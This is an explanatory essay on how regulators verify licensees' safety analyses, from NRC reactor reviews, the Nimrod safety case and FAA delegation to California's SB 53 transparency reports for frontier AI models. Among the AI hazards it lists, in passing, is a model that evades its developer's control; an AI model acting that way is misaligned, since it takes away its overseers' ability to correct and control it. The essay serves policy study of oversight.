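# Penalties for inaccurate safety analyses: how regulators check what licensees and AI developers submit, and when they punish errors

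## Safety analyses, the people who file them and the duty to be accurate

A safety analysis is a document in which a company uses evidence and calculations to argue that an installation or product is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators, aircraft manufacturers and, more recently, companies that train AI models write them. Officials who had no part in the design then rely largely on the analysis to judge the installation or product.

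Companies write their own safety analyses because they hold the drawings and test results and employ the engineers who know why the design changed. A regulator that wanted the same knowledge at first hand would have to repeat much of the work. But the company also wants a favourable answer, and it knows far more than the regulator about its product's weak points. Regulators therefore check some of what they receive and rely on legal penalties to keep the rest accurate. A company that files an inaccurate analysis risks a fine, the loss of its permission to operate or, if somebody lied, a prosecution.

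Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now has the same problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment with a group led by Scott Singer, describes California's response. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state's 2025 law, SB 53, leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims.

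### What the document contains

Reactors are the older example. A company that applies to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants and materials, files a safety analysis report that describes the site and the plant and analyzes hazards such as a broken coolant pipe, a loss of outside power or an earthquake. For each hazard, the engineers state their assumptions, such as the power level at the start, how many seconds the emergency pumps take to deliver water, and which component fails at the worst moment. They then calculate what would happen and compare the result with a limit. For example, the NRC has long required that the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel in a conventional water-cooled reactor stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) after a pipe break. If it does, the engineers conclude that the fuel would survive that accident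 by this measure. Operators must then keep the plant consistent with the assumptions, which includes testing the pumps to show that they still start as fast as the engineers assumed.

An error early in this chain affects the final result. If an analyst enters a pump flow that is too high, the calculated temperature will be too low, even if every later step is correct.

An AI developer's model report has roughly the same outline. California's version is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before it deploys a frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the hazards covered include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and a model that evades its developer's control. A large developer's report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions,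 summarises the risk assessments and their results, and describes the role of outside evaluators. The developer's equivalent of the reactor engineer's heat calculation is an evaluation, which tests what the model can do or tends to do. The developer also chooses many of its own limits, in a safety framework that it publishes and reviews each year. It makes different assumptions too, namely that the testers brought out the model's full ability, that the released version behaves like the tested one, and that users cannot easily remove the safeguards.

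The reader of a model report also gets less information than an NRC reviewer does. California asks for summaries, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that legislators removed requirements to disclose testing details as they narrowed an earlier bill. A reader who doubts a figure usually cannot recalculate it from the report alone. An NRC reviewer can at least ask for the inputs and method behind a questionable temperature, and delay the licence until they arrive.

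Some regulators want the reasoning laid out more explicitly, in a safety case. This is a safety analysis built as an argument that supports claims with evidence, for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators ask for one from nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. For an AI model, the top claim might be that the model, behind the company's own interface and filters, gives a novice no meaningful help with a nerve agent. Narrower claims support it (the model lacks certain knowledge, the filters catch most requests), and each is backed by a test. If a test turns out to be worthless, the regulator can easily see which claims depended on it. Because the argument covers only the stated setting, the company has to make it again if it later publishes the model so that anyone can run it without the filters.

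### Who answers for it

A licensee is a company that holds a regulator's permission to build or operate something, and an applicant is a company seeking that permission. The NRC's Enforcement Policy (2025) often uses "licensee" for both, because the NRC can act against either. The NRC also holds companies responsible for what their employees, contractors and vendors do. It can therefore cite a utility for mistakes in a pipe-break calculation that the utility bought from a consulting firm.

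"Developer" here means a company that trains an AI model, or builds an automated system, and is responsible for its safety documents. A developer usually holds no permission that a regulator could revoke, so regulators have to rely on other penalties.

The most common threat is a civil penalty, a fine that a company can incur without a criminal conviction. Under the NRC's policy, every violation is subject to civil enforcement, and the Department of Justice may also consider prosecuting some. Not every violation brings a fine, and the policy allows much milder responses.

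### The duty of accuracy

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.9, states the duty most plainly. Information that an applicant or licensee provides to the Commission must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records that statutes, regulations, orders or licence conditions require the company to keep, so a false entry in a maintenance log can break the rule before any official asks to see it.

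"Accurate" covers wrong numbers, and "complete" covers reports that leave out an important number even if the rest are right. "Material" keeps the rule from applying to every misprint. Information is material, roughly, if it is important enough that a reasonable official should consider it in deciding. The wording of this test varies between statutes and is the subject of much litigation. The rule does not mention intent, so a company can break it in good faith.

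The second paragraph of the rule requires a licensee or applicant to notify the NRC's regional administrator within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety, or for the common defence and security. The duty does not apply where another reporting rule already covers the information. A company violates this paragraph only if it has itself identified the information as significant and then fails to report it. This is fair to an engineer who misses the meaning of a strange reading, but it also means that, under this paragraph alone, a company that never examines its readings closely is at less risk of a violation than one that recognises a problem and hesitates to report it.

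Section 50.9 had this wording in late 2025. It may have changed since, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026.

### Errors, omissions and lies

Four different faults can produce the same inaccurate document. Suppose an applicant reports a peak temperature of 1,900 °F after a pipe break, but the true figure is 2,300 °F, which is above the limit.

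A safety analysis may be inaccurate because of an honest error, a careless error, an omission or a lie. Suppose the analysis reports the flow of a pump. The error is honest if the engineers measured the flow with a calibrated gauge and checked the reading, but the gauge had a defect that nobody could reasonably have spotted. The error is careless if an analyst copied the flow from a sister plant with bigger pumps and the reviewer signed without looking. In an omission, the report correctly gives the results of nine pump tests but leaves out the tenth, in which the pump started late. In a lie, the staff know that the pump is weak and write down a higher flow.

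The same four faults can occur in a model report. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 5% of a set of hacking tasks. The figure might be too low because the tasks had a hidden flaw, or because the model's tools crashed during the test and nobody checked the logs. The developer might have left out a second run in which the model, with its refusals switched off, solved 40%, or somebody might have changed the number.

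Carelessness and lying describe what people knew and how much care they took, whereas omission describes the form a fault takes and can be innocent, careless or deliberate. An investigator who notices a missing test still has to find out why it is missing. This is often harder than explaining a false number, because there may be no record of anyone deciding to leave the test out.

American regulators treat a violation as wilful if someone committed it deliberately or with "careless disregard" for whether a requirement was met. The word "careless" can also mislead, because an ordinary slip by a tired analyst is not careless disregard. The legal tests for a violation have to distinguish the two.

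The distinctions matter partly because the four cases differ in blame, even though the reactor is equally unsafe in each. Also, if a company is punished as heavily for admitting a slip as for lying, its engineers have a reason to keep quiet about slips, and the regulator never hears of them. The NRC lists prompt identification and correction of violations among the aims of its enforcement, next to deterrence, and the two aims conflict whenever a company finds its own mistake.

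### What the regulator can refuse

How much an inaccuracy matters also depends on what the document is for. In nuclear power, a company needs a licence before it operates, and the safety analysis supports its application. The NRC can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or later suspend the activity. If the analysis is inaccurate, the company may have obtained a licence it should not have had.

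Aviation authorities certify the design for a type of aircraft after the manufacturer shows that it meets the airworthiness rules. The factory then builds hundreds of aircraft to that design. Each aircraft still needs its own certificate, but nobody repeats the whole analysis. This saves a great deal of work, but any error in the original analysis carries over to every aircraft of that type.

Most frontier AI laws require developers to publish and report information, and some also give officials access on demand. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports and to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three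 months. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, while California ordinarily allows 15 days, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and can evaluate the model.

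Under these laws, a developer files its documents and releases its model without waiting for official approval. The state therefore has no licence to revoke if a model report proves false. Penalties for false statements, which can reach $1 million per violation in California, have to deter false reports without the threat of a shutdown, which also deters them in the nuclear industry.

### Is there a licence for frontier models?

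In early December 2026 no American statute required a general licence to train or release a frontier model. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) finds no single, comprehensive federal AI law. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, the section on this framework cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. The European Union has no general licence either. China comes closer, since companies must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer the public generative AI services that could sway opinion, but this requirement does not stop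 anyone training a model.

American practice is less clear than American law, because for 18 days in June one company needed a licence to distribute two models under a law written for exports. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary, treats it as a licence requirement on public distribution. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos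 5* (2026) reports that it had blocked access to the models worldwide. An official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the administration's review framework a "de facto" licensing system, though the administration had not published it and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* makes a similar complaint from a libertarian position, arguing that the executive has kept the power to stop a release or pull a model from the market, with no statute limiting that power. The framework seems to me a "de facto" licensing system only in a weak sense, and is better described as a power to obstruct.

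 Licensing in the nuclear sense comes with published criteria and a decision that an applicant can contest.

Congress may replace this with something firmer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which they regard as formalising what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, so that officials would depend less on the developer's own account. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, not yet introduced as a bill, goes further and would require AI companies to hold a federal charter. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that executives would have to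 certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. None of these proposals is law, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September, which provides for internal and external safety auditors, is voluntary.

For now, a developer that shows a model to federal officials before release is in much the same position as an applicant for a reactor licence, except that there is no published equivalent of section 50.9. The main federal sanction for misleading those officials is the general crime of making false statements to the government, which covers deliberate lies and concealment but not honest or careless errors.

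## How regulators check the safety analysis of a physical plant

NRC staff check a safety analysis for mistakes in a set order. They check that the application is complete, compare it with written guidance, question the applicant, audit its files and publish their findings. Inspectors later check that the plant matches the application.

TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, has recently gone through most of this process. In March 2024 it applied to build a 345-megawatt reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. It took the older of the NRC's licensing routes, in which a company first obtains a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis and later applies for an operating licence with a final one.

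### From application to inspection

Before TerraPower had filed anything, NRC reviewers read a draft of the preliminary analysis and listed the areas where they wanted more information. They also warned that the draft relied on technical reports that the NRC had not finished reviewing or had not yet received.

Once a company files, the staff carry out an acceptance review to decide whether the application contains enough for a full review to begin. A reviewer at this stage will notice that an earthquake study is missing but not that a pump flow is wrong, because nobody has yet checked the figure against anything. The staff also accept some applications that have gaps. The NRC accepted an application from Oklo, another reactor company, in 2020 and denied it in January 2022, because Oklo had still not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which parts of the plant mattered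 for safety.

Specialists then divide the application by subject and compare each chapter with published guidance. For conventional water-cooled reactors they use the Standard Review Plan, which sets out what a reviewer should examine and what the NRC will accept. Reviewers can use it to see that an applicant has skipped an accident or assumed that a damaged component will keep working. The plan helps less with dangers its writers did not foresee. The NRC's *Introduction and General Description of Plant*, the opening chapter of its evaluation of a reactor that Dominion Virginia Power proposed at North Anna in Virginia, gives an example. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the staff had to add a chapter on subjects such as earthquake hazards and instruments for the spent fuel pool. The documents for the reactor design, which the NRC had certified separately, had no matching chapter.

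The Standard Review Plan covers water-cooled reactors, so it did not fit Kemmerer well. TerraPower organised its draft around guidance that the NRC accepts for other types of reactor, written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Reviewers also have to decide how much precision to demand. When NRC staff reviewed a preliminary analysis that followed the same guidance, they accepted averages for the overall risk results, with no range of uncertainty. An average can look acceptable even if the true risk might be several times higher.

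When reviewers find a gap or an inconsistency, they send a written request for additional information. The applicant's written answer is subject to the duty of accuracy in section 50.9. Unresolved points become "open items" in a draft evaluation. These requests work well for resolving contradictions and unexplained assumptions, but a reviewer has no reason to ask about a number that is wrong but plausible.

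The NRC staff also reuse answers from one application when they review another. Dominion switched to a different reactor design in 2010, and Detroit Edison, which wanted to build the original design in Michigan, took over the open items the two applications shared. When Dominion switched back in 2013, the staff compared the two applications, confirmed that Dominion endorsed Detroit Edison's answers, and reexamined the parts that differed. They also did not reopen what the NRC had settled when it certified the design. This avoids much repetition, but a mistake in a shared answer ends up in both plants' analyses.

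In an audit, reviewers read the calculations, drawings and test reports that the applicant keeps in its own files, and talk to the engineers. They can discover, for example, that an analyst copied a pump flow from a sister plant. Talking to the engineers can also resolve in an afternoon a question that would take a month by letter. The NRC staff partly credited extensive audits, along with a core team of reviewers, for finishing the Kemmerer review well ahead of schedule. But auditors see only the files that they ask for or that the company offers, and those files won't show that a pump started late if nobody recorded it. The public also learns less from an audit, because the underlying files mostly stay with the company.

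At the end of the review, the staff publish a safety evaluation that explains why they accepted the analysis, so outsiders can look for weak points in their reasoning. On 1 December 2025 the NRC (2025) announced that its staff had found no safety issues that would rule out a construction permit for Kemmerer. Edwin Lyman, a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected the next day in *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025). TerraPower's design has no conventional containment building and relies instead on a "functional" containment, a set of barriers that together hold back radioactive material. Lyman pointed out that the staff, by their own account, "did not come to a final determination" on whether this containment would perform adequately, because the design was still preliminary.

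NRC rules let an applicant for a construction permit leave some technical questions for the final analysis, so the staff could lawfully postpone this one. Lyman's stronger argument is that the NRC would have trouble acting if it later decided the barriers were inadequate. It is hard to add a containment building to a reactor already under construction, and much harder to refuse a license for a finished $10 billion plant than to refuse a permit. The NRC issued the permit in March 2026, and TerraPower broke ground the following month, according to the Department of Energy.

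During construction, inspectors visit the site and the suppliers to compare what workers build with what the company described. Under the newer combined licence that Dominion sought, the application also lists inspections and tests and the results the finished plant must achieve. Inspectors can find a bad weld or a pump that starts late. They are much less likely to find an error in the analysis that the builders followed, such as calling for a pump that is too small, because the plant still matches what the company described.

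### Sampling and quality assurance

NRC reviewers check only a fraction of the documents that support an application. NuScale Power, which sought certification for a small reactor from 2017 to 2020, submitted about 12,000 pages. By its own account, it made more than 2 million pages of supporting documents available for audit. The NRC's review took well over 100,000 staff hours. Even if the staff had spent 200,000 hours only reading the supporting documents, they would have had at most six minutes per page.

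Checking a sample of calculations is much better at exposing a sloppy company than at finding a single bad mistake by a careful one. Suppose an analysis rests on 1,000 calculations and reviewers pick 50 at random. If one calculation contains a serious error, they have a 5% chance of picking it. If 20 do, they have about a 64% chance of picking at least one.

Reviewers improve their odds of finding errors by concentrating on systems whose failure would do the most harm, on unfamiliar features, and on results close to a limit. They can also run their own calculation for an important accident. When they find an error, they can ask the applicant to search for the same mistake elsewhere. These methods depend on experienced reviewers who know where analyses tend to go wrong.

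For everything outside the sample, the NRC relies on the applicant's quality assurance, the system of procedures and records by which a company checks its own work. NRC rules require such a system for design, purchasing, construction and testing. Someone other than the original designer must verify each safety-related design, for instance by repeating a calculation with a different method or testing a prototype. The company also audits its suppliers, and NRC inspectors check whether the system works.

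It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a calculation was checked than to judge whether the check was good. A second engineer who shares the first one's mistaken assumption will sign the calculation, and the record will show no sign of the error.

### The British safety case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Britain, also checks samples, but it leaves more of the argument to the operator than the NRC does. The NRC sets many limits itself, such as a maximum temperature of 2,200 °F for fuel tubes. British law mostly sets the goal of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator chooses its methods and many of its limits, and argues in its safety case that they are good enough. It also has to arrange its own assessment of the case. If the case is important, engineers who did not write it examine it before ONR does.

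ONR's inspectors then choose which claims to check according to the hazard, and trace each one to its evidence. To check the claim that emergency cooling would survive an earthquake, an inspector might ask for the calculation for the pipe supports, then the test that justified a figure in that calculation, and then the maintenance records of the pumps.

This approach has an advantage with unusual designs, for which nobody has written a standard plan. An operator also cannot defend a dangerous plant by pointing out that it met every rule. But the operator decides how to frame the argument, and an inspector who follows a well-organised argument may find every step sound and never think of a hazard the operator left out. American reviewers can make the same mistake, but they have more fixed requirements to check the document against.

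### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known example of a failed safety case comes from British military aviation. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely reached a duct carrying very hot air in a bay beside a fuel tank. Engineers had created the danger decades earlier by fitting the hot-air ducts and, later, the refuelling equipment.

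The aircraft's safety case was only about a year old. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the work for the Ministry of Defence, and the ministry's project team had completed it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser. The safety case listed the risk of fire from the hot pipe, but the project team had classed it as tolerable. An official who checked only for completeness would have found the hazard listed and classified.

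Haddon-Cave found that when BAE presented its work as finished in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and that its representatives had deliberately not disclosed those figures to the ministry. He also found that QinetiQ supported the work without having read the reports properly, and that the ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task, signed it off. Each organisation could assume that another had done the careful checking. Many of the people involved also believed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

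The ministry also did not have to convince an outside regulator. It operated the aircraft, bought the safety case and judged whether it was adequate. In 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority to separate regulation from operation. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted to keep the method but shorten it and rename it the "risk case", so that its authors would look for dangers rather than proof of safety.

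### Delegation to the manufacturer's staff

Aviation regulators go further than sampling and let a manufacturer's employees make some official findings. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to qualified private persons, and since 2005 it has been able to authorise whole units inside companies. The manufacturer pays the engineers in such a unit, but they act on the FAA's behalf when they find, for example, that a wing component meets the airworthiness rules. At the NRC, companies do their own quality assurance, but agency staff make the regulator's findings.

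The FAA delegates certification work because certifying an airliner takes far more engineers than the agency employs, and because the manufacturer's specialists often know the technology better. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that private designees carried out more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. Delegation lets FAA engineers concentrate on new or critical features.

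One weakness is that the engineer's managers can pressure her, since they control her career and want the approval by a certain date. Another is that the FAA decides what to delegate partly from the manufacturer's own description of the design. If the company describes an important change as minor, FAA staff may delegate an item they should have kept. Both problems came up after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the members of these units and made interference with their work punishable by civil penalty.

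### What the 2026 rules do to the depth of review

The NRC does not let reactor companies make its findings. But its recent rule changes have raised similar questions about how far it can rely on other government departments and how much checking it can give up.

The changes follow from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump issued in May 2025. The order requires deadlines of 18 months for decisions on building and operating new reactors and 12 months for decisions on the continued operation of existing ones, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The NRC's main argument for the wider rewrite is that its rules are out of date. David Curtis, an NRC official, said at a public meeting that some were decades old and no longer made sense, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting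 EO deadline* (2026). He added that the commissioners were moving quickly but had had enough time to keep their independence.

Reviews have become faster. NRC staff finished the Kemmerer evaluation nine months before the original target of August 2026. For projects at operating reactors, the NRC says it has cut its schedule estimates by roughly 40% and its estimates of staff hours by roughly 35%. Outsiders cannot tell whether the staff dropped wasted work or useful checks without a count of the errors reviewers found before and after reviews sped up.

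The loss of experienced reviewers is a clearer reason for concern, because good sampling depends on their judgement. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high attrition at the NRC and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The NRC has also resized its reactor inspection programmes, saving staff and money, according to a statement in the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC’s Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

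#### Relying on other departments' reactor tests

In autumn 2026 the NRC finalised a rule on reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) has already authorised as demonstrations. A company seeking a commercial licence for such a design can cite the authorisation and a successful demonstration as evidence that its safety features work. It must still show how this evidence meets NRC requirements and identify differences in the design, site or hazards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication. Voluntary guidance for applicants has been in effect since 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

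The case for the rule is that measurements from a reactor that has run are usually better evidence than predictions, and that a second government review of the same work takes up scarce staff. "We’re going to build on that work, not repeat it," said Jeremy Bowen, who directs the agency's Office of Advanced Reactors, when the NRC (2026) announced the proposal. But a few years of smooth running provide little evidence about rare accidents, which a demonstration reactor will probably never experience.

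Critics and the agency disagree about whether the review will remain independent. The executive order directs the NRC to consider only the risks of the new commercial use and not to revisit what the departments have already addressed. In its April proposal, the NRC (2026) expected that it would not need to repeat the departments' technical reviews where they covered the same issues. FedScoop reports that after nearly 140 comments, many of them critical, the NRC added a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same and declared that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review". These positions are compatible only if an independent review can consist of checking that the earlier review applies, without redoing it. In that case, the NRC can grant a commercial licence without catching an error that the Department of Energy missed.

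How much this matters depends on how strict the departments are. National Public Radio reported that the Department of Energy had secretly rewritten its safety directives for experimental reactors. Responding in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, Lyman (2026) said the department had cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much to the companies' discretion. Other opponents of the rule fear that the departments will classify some of the data, or tolerate risks that a civilian regulator would not. The NRC's guidance from December 2025 is a partial remedy. It lets NRC staff observe the departments' reviews, ask questions and submit input, as E&E News' *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* reports. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports faster licensing, backed the rule's aim but said that the NRC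 must visibly preserve its independence.

#### Fewer outside readers

Two other changes affect people outside the NRC staff who might notice an error. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that dates from the 1950s, gives the commissioners a separate opinion on reactor safety. A rule published on 17 November limits it to reviews the NRC considers legally necessary and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy", according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee will no longer automatically receive applications to renew a reactor's licence. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change, and concentrating on new technology makes sense for a panel of nine people. But old, familiar equipment can also be dangerous, as the Nimrod's hot-air pipe was. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC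 receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

The second change affects contested hearings, in which opponents of a licence can challenge the safety analysis before a panel of judges. The final rule applies to cases that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the rule sets strict deadlines and no longer requires NRC staff to compile a hearing file for the other parties. The NRC dropped a harsher proposal that would have made challengers argue the merits of an objection before learning whether the judges would hear it.

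#### What is still only proposed

The NRC finished only part of the rewrite by its November deadline. Part 53, a new optional licensing framework for advanced reactors, has been in force since 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. But the largest package, issued in July, is still a proposal as of early December. It runs to 553 pages and combines 17 measures, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed February 2027 for the final version and January 2027 for a separate rule on very small reactors. In comments on the small-reactor rule, the California Attorney General and other states complained that the NRC had not examined the combined effect of all its recent and pending changes. The complaint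 is fair because several of the changes remove different checks on the same analysis.

Under the July package, the NRC (2026) would focus its construction oversight on the systems that matter most for safety. Companies could choose a different quality assurance standard and newer, risk-based methods of safety analysis. Chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", meaning assumptions more pessimistic than safety requires. Some of that pessimism is probably wasteful, but it also protects against mistakes. If engineers assume that a pump delivers 20% less water than it did in tests, the fuel may well survive even if somebody misread the gauge by 10%. With a smaller margin, the same misreading could mean that the fuel's true temperature exceeds the limit, so the accuracy of each number in the analysis would matter more.

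## How regulators check the computer calculations behind a safety analysis

Engineers have to use computer programs, which they call codes, to calculate whether the fuel in a full-size nuclear plant would survive a break in the main coolant pipe. Testing this on a working plant could wreck it and release radioactive material, and would show the effect of only one of many possible breaks. Between 1978 and 1985, researchers at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho staged such accidents on a real reactor, but it produced only 50 megawatts of heat, while a large commercial reactor produces more than 3,000.

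Regulators therefore judge even a physical plant partly by simulation. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* calls the calculated responses to equipment failures a focal point of the review. Engineers also use these results to choose operating limits and the settings at which safety systems start. If a code underestimates how fast the fuel heats up, engineers may accept emergency pumps that start too late.

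### How the NRC accepts a code

Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes the NRC's recommended method for developing and testing accident codes. The agency announced it in the Federal Register (2006), along with a matching chapter of the Standard Review Plan for its own reviewers.

A company submits what the NRC calls an evaluation model. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46), defines this as the computer programs and everything else used in the calculation, including the assumptions, the input values and the procedure for handling input and output. The term is unrelated to evaluations of AI models.

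The developers start by defining the accident and the result they need to predict. For a pipe break, the main result is the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel. Section 50.46 also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen may form. The company has to analyse enough breaks of different sizes and locations to be confident that it has found the worst one.

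Next, a panel of experts lists the physical processes in each phase of the accident and ranks them by their effect on the result. After a large break, most of the water escapes as steam, emergency water refills the bottom of the vessel, and the water then rises around the hot fuel. In this last phase, the result depends heavily on how well steam cools the fuel above the waterline, and little on heat loss through the vessel's outer wall. The panel also records how well scientists understand each process. Developers focus on the high-ranking processes, so they may never test an important one that the panel overlooks.

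They then build the model. The code divides the plant into many small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them from one moment to the next. Some of its equations come from basic physics, such as the conservation of energy. Others are formulas that researchers fitted to experimental data, such as those for how quickly hot metal transfers heat to steam.

Verification means checking that the code solves its equations correctly. Developers can run it on a simple problem with a known answer, such as heat spreading along a metal rod, and repeat the run with smaller volumes. If theory predicts that halving the size of the volumes will cut the error to a quarter, but the error falls only by half, the code probably has a bug. But a code can pass this test and still be useless for a reactor, because its equations may describe boiling badly.

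Developers validate a computer code by comparing its results with measurements. Some experiments isolate one process, such as the cooling of a bundle of electrically heated rods. Others reproduce the whole cooling system at a reduced size, which can distort some processes. For example, a vessel with one-tenth of the height and width has ten times as much wall for each litre of water, so the walls heat or cool the water much faster than they would in the plant. Developers must work out which processes the small model distorts and whether the distortion matters for the result.

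Reviewers also need to know which experiments the developers used to adjust the code. If the developers changed a formula until the code matched a test, the match shows only that the adjustment worked. A correct prediction of a test they had not used is much better evidence that the code is accurate.

Developers must also state how far the result could be from the truth. Section 50.46 requires a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits, and the NRC generally accepts 95%. A common method is to run the code 59 times, each time picking the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges, and compare the hottest run with the limit of 2,200 °F. If 95% of all possible runs would stay below a certain temperature, the chance that all 59 stay below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the hottest run is at or above that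 temperature. The method covers only the uncertainties that the analysts thought to include. If they set the range for pump flow too narrowly, all 59 results may be too low.

Companies can avoid the uncertainty calculation by using an older method, Appendix K, which requires pessimistic assumptions. For instance, analysts must assume that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than an old industry standard predicts. When the NRC first allowed realistic calculations, it explained in the Federal Register (1988) that research had shown true temperatures would be much lower than those calculated with Appendix K. It let companies keep using Appendix K indefinitely because it considered both methods safe enough.

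Finally, the company and the NRC set the conditions under which the code may be used, such as fuel types, pressures and power levels. Using a sound code outside those conditions can count as an error under section 50.46. According to the Federal Register notice, the NRC worded the rule to cover uses that nobody considered in the original review.

The NRC expects developers to document all of this, including the test results, the uncertainty analysis, a theory manual, a user manual, a quality assurance programme, and a description of the evaluation model and how they chose the accident scenario. The user manual matters because two competent analysts can divide the same plant into different volumes and get different temperatures. When the industry complained that the full process was too much for small changes to approved methods, the NRC staff added to the draft guide a graded approach that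 lets developers shorten the process.

### The NRC's own calculations

A reviewer can read all of these documents and still miss a mistake in the calculation, so for important accidents the NRC sometimes runs a confirmatory calculation with its own code. In 1988 it said in the Federal Register that 20 years of experience had shown that the most effective way to review a company's new method was independent analysis with independent methods. This takes a permanent staff of specialists. A research plan from the 1990s shows that the NRC maintained four codes for plant accidents, corrected errors that users found and helped design experiments. It later combined much of this work in a single code called TRACE.

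Suppose a company calculates a peak temperature of 1,900 °F and the NRC's staff get 2,050 °F. Both results are below the limit, but the 150 °F gap needs an explanation. The staff first check whether both models used the same pipe sizes, pump flows and timing. If they did, the staff compare the two simulated accidents moment by moment to find when they diverge. If they find, for example, that one code predicts better cooling by steam, they check which prediction fits the experiments.

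The staff may find that their own model was wrong. If the fault lies with the company, it can correct the analysis, add a margin to cover the difference, or accept a lower power limit. Section 50.46 does not set how large a disagreement must be for an application to fail, so this is a matter of judgement. The NRC can refuse approval if the company cannot justify its result. If a running plant's cooling analysis does not meet section 50.46, the rule lets the director of reactor regulation restrict the plant's operation.

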